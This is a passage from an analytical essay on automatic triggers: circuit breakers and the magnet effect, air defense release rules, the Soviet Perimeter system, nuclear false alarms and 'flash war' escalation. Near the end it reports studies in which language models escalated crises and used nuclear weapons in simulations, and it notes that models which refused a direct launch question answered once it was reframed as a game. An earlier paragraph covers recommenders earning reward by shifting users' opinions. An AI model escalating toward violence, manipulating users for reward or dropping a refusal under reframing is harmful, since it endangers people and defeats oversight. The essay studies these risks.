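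Police software has a similar problem. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) models programs that send officers wherever past records show the most crime. Officers record the crimes they see, so the program keeps sending them back to the same neighborhoods whatever the true crime rates are. In the model, correcting the inputs for where the program had sent officers stopped the loop without changing the program. That is encouraging for air defense, since a military could filter the inputs to a contractor's software even if it couldn't rewrite the software.

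Another remedy is to add a second sensor that the response can't affect, which would read 4 in the example. If the trigger requires both sensors to read 10 or more, it releases no matter how much the response adds. If the system averages them, the reading is 4 + s/2, where s is the amount the response adds. When the response adds 7, the average is 7.5 and the trigger releases, but when it adds 14, the average is 11 and the trigger sticks again. Ensign and colleagues found a similar limit with crime reports from residents, which weakened the runaway loop but could not remove it without the correction to the inputs.

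The first false targets of 1991 came with no warning from the satellites that watched for missile launches, so a rule requiring a satellite warning before firing would have stopped those first shots. But satellite warnings could also be wrong. The Department of Defense counted at least 60 false alarms from other sources during the war and attributed most of them to misread satellite detections of heat. Exploding bombs and flares can both look like a missile launch.

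If each of those alarms had lasted ten minutes, they would have totaled ten hours. Even if all of them had fallen in the first eight days, when they were most frequent, an alarm would have been active about 5% of the time. Only about one of the 20 false Patriot targets would then have coincided with a false satellite warning by chance. The number might have been higher because the same air raids brought both exploding bombs and jamming pods. The rule would also have prevented a battery from firing at a real missile that the satellites missed.

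Release rules are the remaining option. The system could briefly pause its response and take another reading. In the example, the reading would drop from 11 to 4, and the trigger would stay off. A pause is acceptable for a jammer or a decoy launcher, but much less so for the guns and missiles if an attack is still under way.

The lower release threshold suggested earlier, which keeps control from switching back and forth between people and the machine, could do harm here. A trigger that starts at 10 and releases only below 5 works well when the response lowers the reading. If the response adds 5 to the reading, the reading cannot fall below 5, so the trigger would stay on even with no outside threat. Designers need to find out whether a response raises or lowers the reading that triggers it before they choose the gap between the two thresholds.

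Software that learns also needs a remedy in its training. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that the recommender gains no reward by changing those opinions. Threat-scoring software could similarly be trained with rewards based on an independent reconstruction of each track, regardless of what the officer did. The independent model must also exclude the software's influence, or the software will again have an incentive to exert it.

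Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of their environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This brought unwanted behavior close to normal levels in their simple tests, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setup. It did not work in the news recommender. A military could test for the problem more directly in exercises by showing the score to some officers and withholding it from others who face the same radar picture. If officers who see the score enable automatic mode more often, and most of the extra cases are harmless, the score is influencing their decisions without helping them recognize threats.

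## Does a known threshold change the behavior it watches? Evidence from stock markets

Stock markets offer much better evidence than air defense on whether people act differently when they know where a trigger is. Exchanges announce exactly how far prices must fall before trading halts, the halts happen in public, and computers record every trade around them. Militaries keep their firing criteria secret, seldom use them and publish little about the results.

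Stock market circuit breakers also differ greatly from air defense triggers, because they stop trading to give people time to think, while air defense triggers start an action because there is no time to think. A needless activation is also more serious in air defense, where it can kill an aircrew rather than delay some trades.

Some market rules start actions instead of halting them. One is the stop-loss, an order to sell once the price falls to a set level. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated markets in which hundreds of AI programs traded. When the programs used stop-losses, 400 of 450 price shocks grew into collapses of more than half. The first sales pushed the price past other programs' thresholds, and their sales pushed it down further. The paper concludes that a hard limit should halt trading rather than trigger sales. A weapon's trigger is more like a stop-loss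 than a circuit breaker because it starts an action, and some writers fear a similar chain reaction between rival automated forces.

### The American rule

On October 19, 1987, American share prices fell by more than a fifth. The government's inquiry, the Brady Commission, put part of the blame on portfolio insurance, as Kodres recounts in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* Investors who used this strategy had to sell more stock index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) as prices fell, so their selling could cause more selling. Later studies have questioned how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. The Commission recommended halting stocks and futures together, because traders shut out of one market would move to the other.

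Exchanges introduced the first version in 1988. Since 2013 the rule has had three levels, each measured from the previous day's close of the S&P 500 index:

- A 7% fall halts trading for 15 minutes.
- A 13% fall halts it for another 15 minutes.
- A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

The first two levels apply only until 3:25 p.m. The pause gives buyers and sellers time to reconsider and lets clearing houses, which guarantee trades, check that their members can pay.

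The exchanges write this rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, approves it, and the thresholds and the arguments for them are public. The New York Stock Exchange applied in July 2021 to make its trial version permanent, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) granted the request the following March.

The rule's first use went badly. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes how trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. on October 27, 1997, after the Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points, or 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06. By 3:30 the index was down 550 points, which closed the market for the day. Prices stabilized the next day, and the exchanges later switched from points to percentages and set the levels much further apart. Because a fixed number of points is a smaller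 percentage of a higher index, the old trigger had become more sensitive as share prices rose.

### Halts for single contracts and stocks

A five-second halt had much better results. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

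CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to place new orders. It has an interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it. FIA, a futures industry association, reports only a partial recovery: the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

CME's trigger responded when waiting stop-loss orders threatened to set off a chain of sales, the same failure that appeared in the simulation. It did not depend on how far prices had fallen that day.

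The SEC then approved halts for individual stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first version, which stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Exchanges later adopted moving price bands.

On August 24, 2015, a sell-off that began in Asia reached New York, and these rules halted hundreds of stocks and exchange-traded funds, many of them repeatedly. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of investments that trades like a single share. Pollackov, in *SEC Moves to Amend Circuit Breaker Rules*, attributes part of the funds' mispricing that day to a breakdown of trading mechanisms. He worked for a company that sells such funds, so he had reason to blame the rules, but his explanation is plausible because traders can't easily price a basket when some of its shares aren't trading. Halts that make sense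 for individual stocks can therefore cause trouble for other investments.

### China's four-day rule

China adopted a market-wide circuit breaker after its share prices plunged in 2015. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, 2016, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both thresholds, hitting the second only seven minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On January 7 the index reached both again, and the market closed about half an hour after opening, including the 15-minute halt. The CFA Institute calls it the shortest trading day in the market's 25-year history. Regulators suspended the rule that day.

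Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analyzed more than 30 million observations of individual shares from those two days and found that prices tended to fall further as the market neared each level. This effect was stronger near the level that closed the market for the day. The market might still have fallen as far without the rule. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts did not stabilize the market and that they slowed its adjustment to new information.

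The distance between the two levels may also have mattered.

| Halt | First level | Second level | Time from reopening to second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 27, 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 24 minutes |
| China, January 4, 2016 | 5% | 7% | 7 minutes |
| United States, four days in March 2020 | 7% | 13% | Never reached |

In the 1997 and Chinese cases, investors returned from the first halt knowing that a further fall of two or three percentage points would end trading for the day. Anyone who might need to sell had good reason to do so immediately. Three cases can't prove that the narrow gap between thresholds caused the second halt, but designers of any staged trigger should probably make the gap wider.

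### March 2020 and the years since

The American rule halted trading four times between March 9 and 18, 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Experts have drawn different conclusions from these halts.

According to MIAX (2022), an industry working group concluded that the halts worked as intended, seemed to calm the market and did no harm. Kodres thought prices fell faster as they approached the threshold, which suggests the threshold was attracting them. She quotes the New York exchange's report that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7% level for most of the rest of the session. On March 16 it later fell almost twice as far. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, found "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" just before the halts and thought the market would probably have been fine without them (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

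All three views are compatible with the price record, since nobody can rerun those days without the rule.

The United States appears to have had no further market-wide halt. The S&P 500 fell 4.36% on November 5, 2026, its largest one-day drop since April 2025, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) describes a second sharp fall on November 20, which was also well short of 7%.

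South Korea has had far more halts. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when an index falls 8% and again at 15%, and closes the market at 20%. The halt of November 6, 2026, was the tenth that year, according to Yonhap's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). It began at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the market opened. A fall that sudden mostly reflects overnight news, so it is weak evidence of whether traders were rushing to sell before the halt.

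South Korea also has a trigger called a sidecar, which trips before the full circuit breaker. If the main index futures move 5% in either direction for a minute, the exchange suspends orders from computer programs for five minutes. In *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, Im (2026) counted 49 sidecars on the main market by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis. On July 28 and 29, prices kept falling after a sidecar until they set off the circuit breaker. In *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, Lee (2026) reports critics' concern that investors hurry to place orders before the suspension. An economist Lee interviewed considered the fall an inevitable correction of an overheated market. Both explanations may be right, and the counts alone can't distinguish between them.

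### How the prospect of a halt moves prices

Economists call the pull of a known threshold the magnet effect. Panic is one possible cause, but Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which ordinary caution is enough. The 2017 draft sets out the mechanism:

1. Two groups of investors trade a stock and a safe bond during one day. They see the same news about what the stock will eventually pay, but they disagree about what to expect next. One group judges correctly. The other becomes more hopeful after good news and gloomier after bad news.
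2. The more optimistic group borrows from the other to buy extra stock. As long as the market is open, it can sell some stock whenever the price falls, which keeps the debt manageable.
3. If the price falls by a set percentage, the market closes for the rest of the day. Investors who still held borrowed money could then go bankrupt on further bad news without being able to sell. At the moment of closing, the optimists therefore refuse to hold any stock bought on credit.
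4. The pessimists have to hold that stock instead, and they will do so only at a price that reflects their own gloomier view.
5. The optimists can see this coming, so they start to reduce their debts before the price reaches the threshold.

Without a circuit breaker, the price in the draft's model is an average of what each group thinks the stock is worth, weighted by the group's share of total wealth. Suppose that the optimists value the stock at 100 and own 80% of the wealth, while the pessimists value it at 90. The price is then

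0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98

At the moment the market closes, the price must be 90, however rich the optimists are. The prospect of a halt therefore lowers the price by up to eight points, on top of any effect of the news. If the pessimists owned only 5% of the wealth, the normal price would be 99.5 and the extra drop would be larger. This leads to the draft's odd result that a circuit breaker can disturb a market more when there are few pessimists.

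Near the threshold, bad news lowers the price both by making the stock less valuable and by bringing the halt closer, which makes the optimists sell more. Prices become more volatile, and the chance of reaching the threshold rises faster than it would if no halt were possible. The difference is negligible far from the threshold, and it disappears at the very end, when the price would almost certainly have crossed the threshold anyway. People's expectations push the price toward the trigger before the halt begins, whereas in the stuck trigger described in the previous section, the response raised the reading after it had begun.

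The rule still has some of its intended effect. In the draft, it makes very large price swings within a day less common, but it makes medium-sized ones more common and leaves investors worse off overall. In the published version, welfare may fall or rise, because a halt hurts people who trade to share risk but can help if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

The model probably exaggerates the effect of most real halts because it assumes the market stays closed until the end of the day. In the United States, a 7% fall stops trading for only 15 minutes, and being unable to sell for that long is much less frightening.

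### Does the magnet effect appear in real markets?

Full halts are too rare for a good statistical test, so Chen and colleagues studied how the market behaves as it approaches one. Using records of E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, they measured the distance to the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume rose, and large falls became more likely than large gains, all of which fits the model.

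But a market is close to the threshold only when prices have fallen a long way, usually after bad news. Volatility tends to be high on such days with or without a circuit breaker. A cleaner test would compare similar falls when traders know where the threshold is and when they don't.

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 volatility interruptions, which are short automatic halts in single stocks, on two large European exchanges. As prices approached the threshold, trading became less aggressive and prices became less volatile, the opposite of a magnet effect. Falling prices even reversed somewhat. The results were similar whether or not the exchange disclosed its price limits. This is the best evidence that publishing a threshold doesn't have to draw prices toward it, at least if the halt is short.

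*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 empirical studies, of which 21 find a magnet effect and 12 do not. That majority is not very persuasive, because many of the studies examine the same few markets and Sifat and Mohamad wrote some of them. The nine studies of China split four to five, and two that examined the January 2016 episode reached opposite conclusions. The survey also groups daily limits on a stock's price movement with full trading halts, though a price limit can still allow some trading.

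Better data don't explain the disagreement, since 14 of the 21 studies that used prices from within the trading day found the effect, as did seven of the 12 that used only daily figures. The kind of investment may explain more. Three of the five studies of futures and commodities found no effect, compared with nine of the 28 studies of stocks, though five studies are very few. Sifat and Mohamad note that futures have close substitutes, and the model would predict that a trader who can switch to another contract has less reason to fear a halt.

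Some research points to the opposite effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that limits calmed trading. The survey also describes work by Brogaard and Roshak on 2,000 large American stocks before and after single-stock halts began in 2010. They compared these with stocks the rule did not cover, and their results suggest that informed traders held back near the threshold to avoid triggering a halt. That comparison gives their study a stronger design than most of those that only track prices as they approach a limit.

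A market can also fall toward a threshold because buyers leave, even if nobody rushes to sell. Goldstein and Kavajecz, cited in the same survey, found that investors canceled an unusual number of standing offers to buy in the minutes before prices neared the 1997 trigger.

It is hard to judge the effect of circuit breakers by comparing countries. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and suffered some of the largest losses. But countries with fragile markets may be more likely to adopt strict rules.

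A magnet effect is plausible for long halts that investors can't avoid, and the Chinese evidence supports it, though not unanimously. Clapham's findings make it doubtful for brief halts in single stocks. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that known thresholds attract the behavior they are meant to prevent.

### Triggers based on volatility instead of price

Prices should fall when a pandemic closes much of the economy, so a large fall doesn't always mean that a market has stopped working. Chen told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading, and that relying on price alone is "probably not a great idea."

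One alternative is to measure how violently prices move. A simple measure of volatility adds up the squares of all the price changes in a period and takes the square root. Consider two markets that each fall 6% in an hour:

- The first falls by 0.1% every minute. Its volatility is √(60 × 0.1²), or about 0.8%.
- The second alternates between falls of 1.1% and rises of 0.9%. Its volatility is √(30 × 1.1² + 30 × 0.9²), or about 7.8%.

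A price trigger responds the same way to two markets whose prices have fallen by the same amount. A volatility trigger could leave the calmer market open and halt the more volatile one, where something may well have gone wrong.

Regulators could also keep a price threshold but adjust it for how much a market normally moves. If daily changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, a 7% fall would almost never happen. With a standard deviation of 3%, it would happen on about one day in 100, or two to three times a year. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but the comparison shows why China's 5% was a poor choice for a volatile market. Korea's sidecar rules date from 2001, so their record use in 2026 may partly reflect an old threshold in a more volatile market.

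*Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a trading halt that starts when liquidity falls below a minimum. Liquidity is how easily investors can trade without moving the price. The paper shows that this rule also bounds volatility.

Volatility triggers can still create a feedback loop, because traders who fear a halt may sell, which raises volatility and brings the halt closer. Traders will find the halt harder to predict, which could weaken the magnet effect or make everyone nervous earlier. A volatility trigger is also harder to explain to the public. For circuit breakers in general, Winkelmann (2025) weighs the benefits of simple, transparent rules against the bad incentives and slower price adjustment they can cause.

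Volatility triggers can also fire falsely. In the simulation of AI traders, a halt set at three standard deviations fired an average of 0.6 times in a calm hour when 400 programs ran on a DeepSeek model. It fired 2.4 times when the same number ran on Google's Gemini, because those programs bought when prices dipped and so moved the market more. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the averages to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. A setting tuned on one group of traders may therefore work badly on another.

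### What carries over to weapons

The magnet effect depends on people who can see that a threshold is near and will lose an option when it is crossed. A ship's rule that sets a limit of 450 knots doesn't affect the speed or height of a missile in flight, though the people who launch it may choose a different missile if they know the limit. The size of the effect in markets therefore can't be used to estimate how often an air defense system will fire.

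Publishing a weapon's threshold informs enemies as well as friends. Friendly pilots should know roughly what sets off their own side's weapons so they can stay clear. If the crew of the RAF Tornado had known that their descent would look like an attack, they could have flown home differently. But an enemy who learned that a ship switches to automatic mode at ten inbound objects could send nine. Market regulators face less of this problem, since most traders near a threshold are trying to protect their savings, not defeat the rule.

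Regulators have considered uncertainty as a solution. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, whose models the survey describes, proposed adding some randomness to halts so that informed traders couldn't plan around them. A navy could vary its firing criteria for the same reason. The drawback would be greater than in a market, because crews would have to supervise a weapon that behaves differently from day to day.

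A warning in the 2017 draft applies more directly. Regulators who choose a threshold using price records from before the rule existed will underestimate how often it fires, because traders hadn't yet adjusted to it. Engineers who set firing criteria from recorded air traffic could make a similar mistake, since airlines and enemies may also adapt once a battery is in place. The engineers would need to recheck the error rate after the system has been in use for a while.

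The closest parallel to the magnet effect may involve a ship's own crew. Just as a trading halt stops traders from selling, a switch to automatic mode stops officers from approving each shot. An officer who sees eight inbound objects and knows the computer will take over at ten might fire early to keep control of the decision, or might stop examining doubtful tracks because the computer will soon handle them. No published experiment seems to have tested this. A navy could do so in a simulator by giving two groups of crews the same attack, telling only one group where the threshold is, and comparing how quickly and accurately they fire before the computer takes over.

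## Do automatic responses deter attack or make accidental war likelier?

An enemy who knows about a trigger can plan around it, but may also decide not to attack. During the Cold War, American strategists made a case for automatic nuclear retaliation on the grounds that it could deter an attack, and the Soviet Union built part of a system to carry it out.

### A response that nobody can call off

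A country that has suffered a nuclear attack can't restore its own cities by destroying the attacker's, so an attacker might bet that the country's leaders would not retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and argued that a threat becomes believable if the person making it gives up the power to withdraw it.

Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, later illustrated this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver has to, but this works only if the other driver sees it happen.

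In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn described an extreme version of the idea, an imaginary Doomsday Machine whose computer would destroy all human life if its sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn thought the machine would be a useful deterrent in some ways because it would be frightening, certain to respond and easy to understand. He still rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

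Some algebra shows when certainty is worth having. Suppose an attacker would gain G from an unanswered attack and lose L if the victim retaliated, and puts the chance of retaliation at r. On average, attacking doesn't pay if

r > G ÷ (G + L)

A 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack if the attacker would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as it could gain from the attack. When leaders would probably retaliate anyway, the chance is already far higher than 1%, so making the response automatic adds little deterrence against an enemy who calculates this way. It adds most when the enemy thinks a first strike could kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation (a "decapitation" strike).

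Against that benefit stands the risk that the trigger fires when nobody has attacked. An automatic response is worth having only if

(fall in the yearly chance of attack) × (harm of an attack) > (added yearly chance of a false trigger) × (harm of a false trigger)

Suppose the chance of attack is one in 500 a year and the automatic response halves it. If an accidental war would do as much harm as a deliberate one, the system must average no more than one false trigger per 1,000 years to avoid doing more harm than good. By the testing rule given earlier, demonstrating this reliability would take about 3,000 years of operation without a false trigger.

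A trigger also can't prevent more attacks than would have happened without it, so the less likely an enemy is to attack, the fewer false triggers are acceptable. A secret trigger can still fire by mistake, but it can't deter attackers who don't know it exists.

### Perimeter

The Soviet system called Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, came closest to Kahn's machine. Soviet leaders feared that missiles launched from submarines or Western Europe could kill them within minutes. They also had reason to worry about their communications, because launch orders in the early missile force traveled over the military's general-purpose network (Podvig, 2025).

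The fullest accounts come from the journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), and from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear communications, including Perimeter. Nicholas Thompson's 2009 article in *Wired*, which drew heavily on Yarynich, gives this sequence:

1. In a crisis, a senior official activates the system, which otherwise lies mostly dormant.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground shocks, radiation and changes in air pressure.
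3. If they find them, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and no further signs of attack appear for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to the duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. The officers launch command missiles, which broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles as they fly.

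Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that the system had three duty officers and entered service in 1985. Its last step had worked in a test in November 1984. Blair (1993) recounts in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart and at first saw nothing unusual.

The main dispute is about step four. Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote that the system let thousands of warheads launch "automatically" if the top commanders were dead. Yarynich replied in the *New York Times* in 1994 that people remained in the chain. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the Soviet missile forces, told an American interviewer in 1992 that sensors alone could set off a launch. But the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said that engineers had designed such a system and Marshal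 Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it.

Part of the disagreement may be over what "automatically" means. Once a command missile is in the air, its signal can launch missiles from their silos with no living crew, so the launch is automatic even if people made the decision. Hoffman also concluded that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic system and chosen one with a small crew. His account seems the most likely, though he and Thompson both relied on Yarynich, so their accounts aren't independent.

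If that account is right, Perimeter was semi-automatic at the decisive moment. But the duty officers would have been underground, cut off from their commanders, with instruments indicating nuclear explosions overhead. They would have had even less information to check the machine against than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if its purpose was to deter. According to The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, Yarynich saw another purpose for it, as insurance against hasty decisions based on unverified information. Leaders who received a warning of incoming missiles could activate the system and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if they died. Without it, they might have felt they had to launch before they knew whether the warning was true.

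This argument is better than the one from deterrence, and it works even if the system is secret. But it assumes that Soviet leaders would have trusted the system enough to wait, a choice they never had to make.

Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, could still have gone wrong. RAND, an American research organization, treats a false indication of attack from the system as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war between the United States and Russia. An earthquake might shake the ground and cut cables, but it would give off no radiation. A single nuclear bomb in Moscow, set off by terrorists or by accident during a crisis, could produce real signs of an explosion and also silence the General Staff. That one explosion would meet two of Perimeter's conditions, and the retaliation might hit a country that had not attacked.

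The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. It is not publicly known how much of the current version depends on people.

### American commanders with authority in advance

The United States dealt with the risk of a decapitating attack by giving authority to people rather than machines. Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons in air defense in 1956 and broader advance authority the following year. Instructions completed in 1959 allowed certain senior commanders to order nuclear strikes if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. Kennedy left the arrangement in place, and Johnson renewed it in 1964. Less is known about how authority was delegated in later decades.

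Both countries made lost contact a condition for passing authority down, but lost contact proved a poor sign of war. Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, studied command arrangements in the Pacific around 1960. He later wrote that atmospheric conditions cut communications between Washington and Hawaii for part of an average day, and that commanders had passed the authority on to their subordinates.

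| | Perimeter, in Yarynich's account | American advance delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier human act | Leaders activate it in a crisis | The president signs standing instructions |
| Evidence of attack | Sensors detect nuclear explosions | A commander judges the situation |
| Lost contact | The system checks its links | The commander tries to reach the president |
| Who can launch | Duty officers in a bunker | Senior commanders, and in places their subordinates |
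| When the authority is live | During a crisis | All the time |

An American commander could use knowledge that no sensor had, such as whether radio contact usually failed at that hour. But the commander could act without an instrument confirming an explosion, and the authority was in force even when there was no crisis. Washington also kept its delegation secret for decades, so neither arrangement did much to deter attack in the way Schelling had in mind, unless the other side guessed that it existed.

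### Two false alarms

On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system. Screens at the air defense command in Colorado, at the Pentagon, and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Within minutes, officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found that they had detected nothing.

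On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too.

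What an automatic trigger would have done depends on what it was connected to.

| A trigger that launches when | November 1979 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| The warning system reports an attack | Launches | Launches, unless the minimum is above five missiles |
| Satellites and radars both report one | Holds if it reads the sensors directly; could launch if it reads the central computer | Holds |
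| Perimeter's conditions are met, with no crew to approve | Holds; no explosions | Holds; no explosions |

The first kind of trigger fails badly in the comparison given earlier. Even one false launch in a 40-year Cold War is a rate of 2.5% a year. If an accidental war would have been as bad as a deliberate one, the trigger would have had to lower the yearly chance of a Soviet attack by 2.5 percentage points to offset that risk. Anyone who thought the chance was already below 2.5% should have rejected the trigger.

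Neither country is known to have connected a warning system directly to its missiles. The United States did plan for launch on warning, in which the president orders a launch while enemy missiles are still in the air. As the National Security Archive (2019) recounts, Blair and other insiders warned that a failure of the warning system could lead to an accidental launch. A president with a few minutes to judge a warning of incoming missiles would face much the same problem as the captain of the Vincennes, with far more at stake.

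The two false alarms are good evidence against acting on warning alone, but much weaker evidence that people will always catch the error. Officers had other sensors to check both times, and Petrov happened to doubt a new system. The record may also be biased towards alarms that people caught, because a missed one might have started a war that left nobody to record it.

### The "flash war" argument

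The alarms of 1979 and 1983 each involved one country's machines, but some writers worry more about two automated forces reacting to each other, as trading programs did in the flash crash of May 2010. In their scenario, one side's system fires, the other's treats the shot as an attack and fires back, and leaders learn of the war after it has begun. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists such "flash wars" among the dangers critics expect from military AI, along with planners who rely on brittle recommendations they can't inspect.

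Whether an exchange of fire grows depends on how many shots each shot provokes. At an average of 1.5, one shot leads to about 58 in the tenth round of replies, while at 0.8 the exchange dies out after about five shots in total. Systems that react in ten seconds could get through ten rounds in under two minutes, before most leaders had been told about the first.

The average effect of the weapons that exist now is probably close to zero. When Aegis, Patriot or Phalanx destroys an incoming missile, the other side's defenses have nothing to shoot at. A loop, in which each side's automatic fire triggers the other's, needs automatic weapons with permission to attack ships, aircraft or launchers. Defensive equipment can still provoke an attack, as a Patriot radar did when it targeted an American F-16 in 2003, but in that case the pilot decided to fire.

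Missile flight time also slows escalation. Share prices can move in milliseconds, but a missile flying at 700 meters per second takes about 71 seconds to cover 50 km. If each side waits for a hit before firing back, ten rounds take more than 13 minutes, which gives someone time to intervene. Triggers that respond to launches would not leave enough time, because sensors can detect a launch almost at once.

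A third objection is that restraint may be easier when an attack destroys machines rather than people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. It would have been harder not to retaliate if Iran had killed a crew.

The comparison with markets understates the danger because a single exchange could pause trading for everyone in 2010, while no outside body can pause the defenses of two rival navies. A navy that paused its defenses alone might lose its ships. Rivals could perhaps agree in advance on what their automatic systems may attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on rules for encounters at sea.

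No flash war is known to have happened. The argument has to rely on analogy and on games.

### What RAND's players did

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies in a future East Asian crisis. People played the governments, and both sides had advanced AI and autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much their forces did without human approval.

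The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that players did not intend. Players also changed the degree of autonomy to signal resolve, much as Schelling would have predicted. A government that hands control to its machines shows that it may be unable to back down. But the signal works only if the enemy can observe the setting and reads it correctly, and a software setting is hard to observe.

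This was a single game with one scenario, so it shows that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is. No comparison game had people approve every shot, so the players may have escalated because they were in a crisis, regardless of their weapons. Wong and colleagues recommended running more scenarios and thought that past shootings of friendly and civilian targets could help explain how more advanced systems might fail.

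### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have run similar games with language models making the decisions. They can run hundreds of these games cheaply, which solves one problem with RAND's method, but nobody knows how closely a model's behavior matches that of a government or a weapon.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight countries over 14 turns, with the same language model running all eight in each simulation. They tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases the models used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players for comparison.

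Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices but differed on particular actions, and the models' answers could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no meaningful difference to what it did, which makes it a poor substitute for a real cabinet.

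*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most direct test of Schelling's idea. Three AI models played 21 nuclear crises against one another, choosing from a range of actions up to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, though full strategic attacks were rare. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and conflicts sped up when each side believed the other's threats.

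That last result fits poorly with the theory that a credible response deters attack, but 21 games among three models are a small sample. The games also start in a crisis, so they leave out every attack that deterrence had already prevented, and the models faced no real losses if they were attacked.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models as advisers to a fictional country, Alpha, which was competing with its neighbor, Beta, for a resource. Each round, the models chose a pressure level from 0, doing nothing, to 10, a nuclear launch. The rules favored a launch, because only Alpha had nuclear weapons and using them destroyed Beta and won the game. The researchers kept the earlier rounds the same and changed only the language of the prompt, so any difference in the tenth round came from the language. The models were less likely to recommend a strike when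 prompted in Japanese.

Alpha loses nothing by launching in that game, so the game can't test deterrence. But it shows that a detail with no military meaning can affect the advice. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the choice as a move in an academic game. It's unclear which behavior would appear if a model treated the crisis as real.

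League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and concluded that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. The cause might be the stories and histories in a model's training data, the prompt, or the actions on offer. Until someone separates these, the simulations are a reason to keep language models away from launch decisions, but they can't be used to estimate a probability for the comparison given earlier.

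### What governments have promised

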